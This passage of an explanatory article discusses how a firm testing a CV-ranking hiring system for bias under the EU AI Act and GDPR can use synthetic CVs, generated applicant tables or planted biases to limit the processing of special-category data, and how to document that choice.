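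Article 59 will rarely help the maker of a hiring tool. The system must protect a substantial public interest in public safety and health, the environment, sustainable energy, transport and infrastructure, or the quality of public administration and services. A public employment service that matches jobseekers with vacancies might qualify under the last of these, but a commercial CV ranker for supermarkets could hardly do so. The provider must also keep the data isolated and may not let the testing affect decisions about the people concerned. According to the European Commission's *Recital 140* page, all other duties under data protection law still apply.

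Article 59 contains a wider preference for non-personal data, but it applies only inside a sandbox and only for a few public purposes. Its wording also treats synthetic data as non-personal, whereas Article 4a does not, which is wise because a generated record can closely resemble a real applicant.

### What does "effectively" mean?

The Act doesn't define "effectively". If the permission to use sensitive data applied only when every alternative was useless, it would almost never apply, because a test with invented names nearly always provides some information. If it applied whenever sensitive data was somewhat more accurate, it would apply nearly all the time, although the legislators called it exceptional.

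A more workable reading is that other data are effective if the tester can use them to answer a specific question precisely enough to act on the result. If the firm has decided in advance not to accept an ethnic gap of more than five percentage points, a synthetic test that can't distinguish a gap of two points from one of twelve would not be effective. Extra cost or inconvenience alone should not make other data count as ineffective, since the condition concerns what the data can achieve.

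Detection and correction may also need different data. Invented CVs might show that the ranker gives lower scores to CVs with foreign diplomas, and the firm could remove that penalty without knowing any applicant's origin. But it might still need real data to check whether the correction closed the gap in actual shortlists.

The firm has to show that other data would not be adequate. Condition (f) requires it to record why, and the GDPR makes whoever controls the processing responsible for proving that it was lawful. No authority has to approve the decision beforehand, but a data protection authority may demand the reasons later. An employer that tests under Article 4a(2) has the same burden.

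The text doesn't clearly require a firm to run a synthetic test first. If the firm is studying the careers of its actual applicants, a reasoned explanation of why invented careers can't answer its question may be enough. But if it is checking whether names affect the ranking, it would struggle to justify skipping a synthetic test it could run in an afternoon.

A firm can also make the opposite mistake of relying on synthetic data that are too weak. Article 4a does not prevent this, but Article 10 does from December 2027, because it requires testing data to be sufficiently representative and suited to the setting. In the text published by Osborne Clarke, the definition of testing data covers any data used for an independent evaluation before the system is sold, whether real or synthetic. A firm that tests only with synthetic CVs must therefore be able to show that those CVs meet Article 10's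 requirements.

### Paired CVs from a template

The simplest synthetic data are the paired CVs that researchers use to audit language models. The tester writes a set of CVs for a vacancy, some strong and some weak, and leaves one field, such as the name, for a script to fill. The tester should use several names for each group, so that the result doesn't depend on one name's other associations. If the ranker's output varies from one run to the next, the tester should run each copy several times.

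Suppose the firm tests 1,000 pairs. In 60 pairs only the CV with name A passes, and in 30 only the CV with name B passes. In the other 910, both pass or both fail. The gap is (60 − 30) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points in favour of name A. McNemar's statistic is (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10. If the name made no difference, a value this high would occur in fewer than two in a thousand tests. The slightly more cautious version that Gao and colleagues used gives 9.3 and leads to the same conclusion.

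A smaller test could easily have missed the gap. With 200 pairs and the same proportions, 12 pairs would favour name A and 6 would favour name B. The statistic would be 2, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. Copying the same few CVs doesn't solve this, because 1,000 pairs made from ten CVs contain much less information than 1,000 pairs made from different CVs.

The result is strong evidence that the name changes the ranker's output, at least for these CVs, this vacancy and this version of the software. It doesn't show how large the advantage is in relative terms, because that also depends on how many pairs had both copies pass. If both copies passed in 200 pairs, the selection rates would be 26% and 23%, a ratio of 0.88. If both passed in 20 pairs, the rates would be 8% and 5%, a ratio of 0.63.

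It also does not show a 3-point gap in the supermarket chain's real shortlists. Suppose the ranker deducts two points from every CV with name B and the cut-off is 70. A CV that would otherwise score 71 now fails, but one that would score 85 still passes. The size of the gap therefore depends on how many CVs lie just above the cut-off, which the tester chooses in a synthetic test. In the real applicant pool, the same deduction might keep far more people from getting an interview, or almost none. The two groups may also differ in experience, and recruiters may not follow the ranking.

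Paired CVs reveal only the effects of what the tester varies, but the tester can vary career breaks and foreign diplomas as well as names. Suppose a two-year break lowers the pass rate by 10 percentage points, and public statistics suggest that 30% of women but only 5% of men in the occupation have had one. Breaks alone would put women's pass rate about 2.5 points below men's (10 × 0.25), and this estimate doesn't require recording any applicant's sex. It does assume that the statistics fit the chain's applicants and that a break lowers the pass rate equally for men and women. The tester also has to think of testing career breaks.

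### CVs written by a language model

Template CVs tend to look alike, while real ones vary in length, tone and layout. A language model can write CVs describing thousands of different careers in several languages. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, did this for Malt, a platform for freelancers. They derived 134 occupations, and the skills typical of each, from 660,000 anonymised profiles and 124,000 project records. A Google Gemini model then wrote tasks and projects for each occupation and combined them into 4,019 profiles, with some deliberate typing errors.

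They also made 669 "twins", copies of profiles with only the grammatical gender changed, for example in pronouns, adjective endings and job titles. They ranked each profile and its twin separately against the same competing profiles. They tested eleven embedding models, the same kind of text-matching model that Wilson and Caliskan audited. The table shows the range across these models when the search was a full project description.

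| Language | Average change in rank | Top-ten overlap |
|---|---|---|
| English | Less than half a place | 100% |
| Dutch | None | 100% |
| French | 106 to 525 places | 0% to 83% |
| Spanish | 80 to 471 places | 33% to 100% |
| German | 97 to 457 places | 0% to 84% |

The overlap is the share of cases in which both versions reached the top ten, out of those in which at least one did. Most of the large changes in rank happened far below the profiles a recruiter would read, but the low overlaps show that some also happened at the top. One widely used model moved French profiles by 525 places on average and almost always ranked the masculine version higher. Another, Arctic Embed (v2, l), was the best at finding suitable freelancers from project descriptions and showed little bias towards either gender, though its rankings moved by more than 110 places.

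A firm that tested its ranker only in English would have missed nearly all of this. These results are a good reason to read Article 10(4), the rule on local conditions, as requiring tests in every language the ranker handles.

Jouanneau and colleagues acknowledge that the Malt profiles have limits. The gender test leaves out names, career gaps and broader stereotypes about occupations. The generated profiles use about 22,000 different words, compared with 33,000 in an equally large sample of real ones, and cover mainly office-based technology jobs. Only one person checked the twins. Jouanneau and colleagues also warn that a good result doesn't prove a model is fair, and that their benchmark is not a conformity assessment under the AI Act.

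A language model can also add stereotypes to the CVs it generates. If the firm asks for "a CV of a female warehouse worker" and then for "a CV of a male warehouse worker", the model may give the woman more part-time jobs or softer adjectives. A gap in the ranker's scores could then come from those differences rather than from bias in the ranker. The firm can avoid this by generating one CV and changing only the signal it wants to test, as the Malt team did with its twins. It should also use a different model from the one behind the ranker, because Xu and colleagues found that some models favour their own writing. If that effect lifted every test CV far above the cut-off, it would hide a gap that real applicants face.

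### Tables generated from real applicants

A generative model fitted to the chain's applicant records is meant to reproduce how ethnic origin, education, address and experience go together among those applicants, which templates and free-standing language-model CVs do not. The firm starts with a table in which each row describes an applicant, including the person's group, and removes names and contact details. It then fits a model to the table, draws new rows from the model, and checks that the new table has similar patterns. Finally, it runs the new rows through the ranker and compares the groups.

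*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) lists several such models, including CTGAN, which trains two neural networks against each other. One generates rows, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. A good generator can preserve links that a template leaves out. If applicants of Turkish origin live mostly in a few districts and the ranker deducts points for distance, the synthetic applicants should show the resulting gap even if the firm never thought of distance. But the method suits rankers that use tables. For a ranker that reads text, the firm would have to turn each row into a CV, and the wording could introduce new bias.

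The generator also copies the flaws of the applicant pool. If the chain's advertisements reached few women, the table will contain few women and no information about those who never applied. If the table includes past interview decisions, the generator will reproduce any prejudice in them. If the firm removed the differences between groups, the table would look fair, but the firm could no longer use it to measure how unfair the real process was.

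Generating more rows does not make the estimate for a small group more reliable. In the earlier example, 20 applicants with Turkish names had a selection rate of 20%, with a plausible range of about 8% to 42%. A generator could turn these 20 people into 2,000 synthetic applicants with the same rate, and the usual formula would then give a range of 18% to 22%. The extra precision is false, because all the generator's information about the group still comes from 20 people.

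### Do synthetic copies give the same result?

Research is encouraging, but the results are not precise enough for many hiring tests. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) compared fairness measures on original datasets and on synthetic copies made with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the output, usually by adding random noise. The measures differed by less than 0.1 on average for every dataset and model, and the paper concludes that such copies can be good enough for auditing.

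An error of 0.1 would be too large for the supermarket chain, where the gap between men and women was 9 percentage points, or 0.09. A copy off by 0.1 could show no disadvantage for women, or one of 19 points. The actual error may be much smaller, since 0.1 is only an upper limit on the averages, but a firm can't assume this for its own data. It would have to check the copy against the real records, which requires access to the data it hoped to avoid using.

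Other research, cited in *Beyond Internal Data*, found that tests on limited real data were unreliable, while synthetic test data made it possible to examine subgroups and changed conditions in more detail. This is a convincing case for using synthetic data for questions such as what would happen if twice as many older people applied. But synthetic data doesn't solve the problem of the 20 applicants unless the generator has reliable information about the group from another source.

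Jouanneau and colleagues instead measured usefulness by training a search model on synthetic profiles and testing it on real ones. The model achieved 80% of the improvement that training on real data brought. That is a good result for search quality, but it provides little evidence about fairness, because synthetic data can capture which skills suit which job and still misrepresent how a minority's careers differ from everyone else's.

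### The generator may need the data it replaces

A generator must learn ethnic differences from some source before it can reproduce them. If that source is applicants' records, the firm has to process those applicants' ethnic origin before it has any synthetic data. Fitting the generator then uses special category data, and the firm needs Article 4a or another exception for that step. Using synthetic data therefore doesn't by itself show that the firm complied with condition (a).

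FINDHR, an EU-funded research project with 13 partner organisations, avoided this problem by asking volunteers to donate their CVs. Between June 2023 and May 2024 it collected 1,211 CVs from across Europe, along with the donors' age, gender, religion, origin and any disability. Saldivar and colleagues used 948 of these CVs. They removed identifying details, translated the texts into English, and wrote a program that recombined degrees, jobs and skills from different donors. The program produced 2,218 synthetic CVs, and they kept the 1,730 that a reviewer considered coherent.

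To protect the donors, the program needed more than 20 real CVs for any combination of characteristics. As a result, each synthetic CV represents only one characteristic, so the dataset can show a woman or a member of an ethnic minority, but not a woman who belongs to an ethnic minority. It contains no disabled applicants, although 84 donors had reported a disability, and no religion other than Christianity. The rule therefore tended to exclude the groups whose sensitive data a tester would most like to replace.

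The quality checks may have removed some bias that a tester would want to find. The reviewer rejected careers that seemed implausible. Saldivar and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who later works as an accounting assistant, but they accept that such careers exist. A refugee who ran a company at home and now does junior office work might have such a CV, and a ranker might well misjudge it. Translation is another problem, because most of the donated CVs were in Spanish, and translating them into English removes the grammatical gender that the models in the Malt study reacted strongly to.

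The researchers validated the dataset by comparing it with the donated CVs one characteristic at a time, and found broadly similar distributions. They also asked 300 online workers to tell real CVs from synthetic ones, and the workers were right only 53% of the time. This shows that the synthetic CVs look real, but a bias test needs a ranker to produce the same gap on them as on the donated CVs, and neither check shows that it would.

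A commercial provider couldn't download the dataset, because the licence covers researchers at established academic institutions in the EU. It could copy the method, or use the code that FINDHR has published for writing CVs in tourism, education and the arts. Maddii reports that Anna Gatzioura, one of the dataset's creators, recommended synthetic data for tests before a system goes into use and real data for monitoring afterwards. For that monitoring, FINDHR produced an "Equality Monitoring Protocol", which AlgorithmWatch's *Project “FINDHR”* page describes as combining legal and technical methods to check live recruitment systems.

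### When is a synthetic record personal data?

A CV that a tester invents from a template describes nobody, even if someone happens to have the same name. A record from a model fitted to real applicants might describe a real person, because the model may reproduce an unusual applicant almost exactly, such as the only blind pharmacist who applied in a small town. Anyone who knows her could recognise her and learn whatever else the record contains.

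The closest guidance comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), although the case concerned pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It passed some of the pseudonymised comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB had not told them their comments would be shared.

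The Court held that pseudonymised data may be personal data for an organisation that can still identify the people, but not for a recipient that can't. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the test considers all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone. But the Board's duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could later identify them.

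For synthetic data, this suggests that the same table could be personal data for the software firm, which still has the original records, but anonymous for an outside auditor. It also means that the firm has data protection duties even if no synthetic row resembles any applicant. When it collects applicants' ethnic origin and fits a generator to the records, it is processing personal data and must inform the applicants.

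The firm can reduce the risk by searching for near-copies, as Saldivar and colleagues did, and by leaving out rare combinations, but a bias test often needs those combinations. Anonymised records have the same weakness. For the European project AEQUITAS, the engineering company Akkodis prepared 21,377 entries from its recruitment in Italy between 2019 and 2023. It replaced candidates' names with codes and removed their citizenship, which carried a high risk of identifying them. This protected the candidates but removed one of the most useful fields for testing for bias by origin. If Akkodis can still link the codes to names, the entries may also remain personal data for Akkodis.

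After the firm has deleted the sensitive data, it can still use a synthetic copy to test later versions of the ranker. If the copy is truly anonymous, the firm may keep it and share it with an outside auditor. The firm also needs to check that the generator is anonymous, because a model that has memorised applicants' data can reveal it.

### Data with a known bias

Testers don't always need realistic applicants. To check whether a bias test works, it helps to have data in which the right answer is known. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) describes a dataset of 10,000 invented candidates and 34 vacancies, with disparities deliberately built in between some groups but not others. A good fairness tool should flag only the disadvantaged groups. A firm could check its own test in the same way, by making the ranker deduct two points from one group and seeing whether the test detects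 it.

Synthetic data built from a causal model need no sensitive information about real applicants. The designer can take the relationships between variables from experts or published research and set the strength of each. *Synthetic data for recruitment* (Iommi, Mastropietro et al., 2025), produced within FINDHR, provides job offers and CVs generated this way. A designer could, for instance, add a link between gender and working hours and check whether a ranker selects applicants who work fewer hours for interview less often. The result shows what the ranker would do if that link existed, so it is only as realistic as the assumed link.

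AEQUITAS tested bias corrections on deliberately skewed data. According to AIODP's *AEQUITAS* (2025), its generator can produce both "bias-free" and strongly polarised datasets. The team tested three corrections at the staffing company Adecco, whose software ranks candidates for recruiters. The best was adversarial debiasing, which trains one model to make good predictions while a second is trained to predict the candidate's group from them. It still outperformed the alternatives on the polarised data, but its performance declined when minority groups became very small. The firm could use such a test to find out when a correction becomes unreliable.

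The Adecco study also found that the software lowered the scores of candidates who lived further from the employer. The researchers found this by tracing each step of the scoring, not by generating data. Where the provider has access to the ranker's rules, the tester can learn from them which proxies to put in the templates, without any loss of privacy.

### Choosing and documenting the data

The Act doesn't prescribe a procedure, but a firm could follow these steps to meet condition (a) and gather the reasons for condition (f).

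1. Write down a question that a test can answer, with the group, the job, the country, the stage of hiring and the smallest gap that would matter.
2. Check whether the answer requires special categories of data. If it doesn't, Article 4a does not apply, though the GDPR's ordinary rules do.
3. Use paired CVs to test whether the ranker reacts to direct signals, such as names, in each language it handles.
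4. Plant a bias of the size that matters and confirm that the test finds it.
5. Vary likely proxies, such as career breaks, foreign diplomas and distance, and combine the results with public statistics or anonymised records.
6. If part of the question remains open, record which part and why other data can't answer it. Then collect the smallest adequate sample under all six conditions.
7. Delete the sensitive data on time, and add any newly discovered proxy to the templates.

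The last step can reduce the need for sensitive data over time. If real data show that the ranker undervalues Turkish diplomas, the firm can add such diplomas to its paired CVs and check every later version of the ranker for that fault without asking anyone about their origin.

The table applies the procedure to three characteristics.

| | Sex | Ethnic origin | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special category? | No | Yes | Yes, as health data |
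| Signals to vary in synthetic CVs | Names, grammatical gender, career breaks | Names, languages, foreign diplomas | Breaks for illness, membership of a disability organisation |
| What may remain open | Results for real applicants | How real careers combine several disadvantages | Effects of timed, spoken or video tests |
| Likely next step | Compare real selection rates | Voluntary survey under Article 4a | Trials with disabled volunteers |

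To test for sex bias, the firm should not spend months building a synthetic applicant pool if the chain already knows how many men and women it shortlisted. The firm can use those real figures to measure any gap directly, and Article 4a doesn't require it to try anything else first. Synthetic CVs are still useful before the first sale, when there are no shortlists yet, and for finding the cause of a gap.

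For ethnic origin, synthetic tests should normally come first. If they leave the main question open, the firm's record might read as follows:

The question was whether the ranker shortlists applicants of Turkish origin for store-manager jobs in Germany at least five percentage points less often than other applicants. In 3,000 pairs of CVs, changing the name produced a gap of less than one percentage point. A Turkish diploma lowered the pass rate by eight percentage points. Public statistics do not show how many applicants for these jobs hold such diplomas or how much German experience they have, so six employers will run a voluntary survey and send the firm only totals.

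This entry records what the synthetic test found and what it could not find. It would not be enough to write that synthetic data are less accurate than real data, because that is nearly always true. Each of the six employers would also need its own record, because each would be processing data on its applicants' ethnic origin.

Disability is the hardest of the three to test for, because it covers very different conditions and a CV often reveals none of them. Paired CVs can show whether the ranker penalises a break for illness more than an equally long break for travel, but not whether a video interview misjudges someone with a speech impairment or a timed test disadvantages someone who uses a screen reader. Real selection rates may not answer these questions either. If 15 of 1,000 applicants report a disability and each has a different one, the group's selection rate reveals little about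 how the system treats any particular disability, and it would be hard to argue that collecting the data for that purpose is strictly necessary.

The firm would learn more by asking people with different disabilities to try the tool and explain where it doesn't work for them. As with donated CVs, volunteers' explicit consent is easier to defend than applicants' consent. Ten such trials would not produce a selection rate, but they could reveal that the answer scorer treats a long pause as a wrong answer. The firm could then correct that without compiling a list of disabled applicants.
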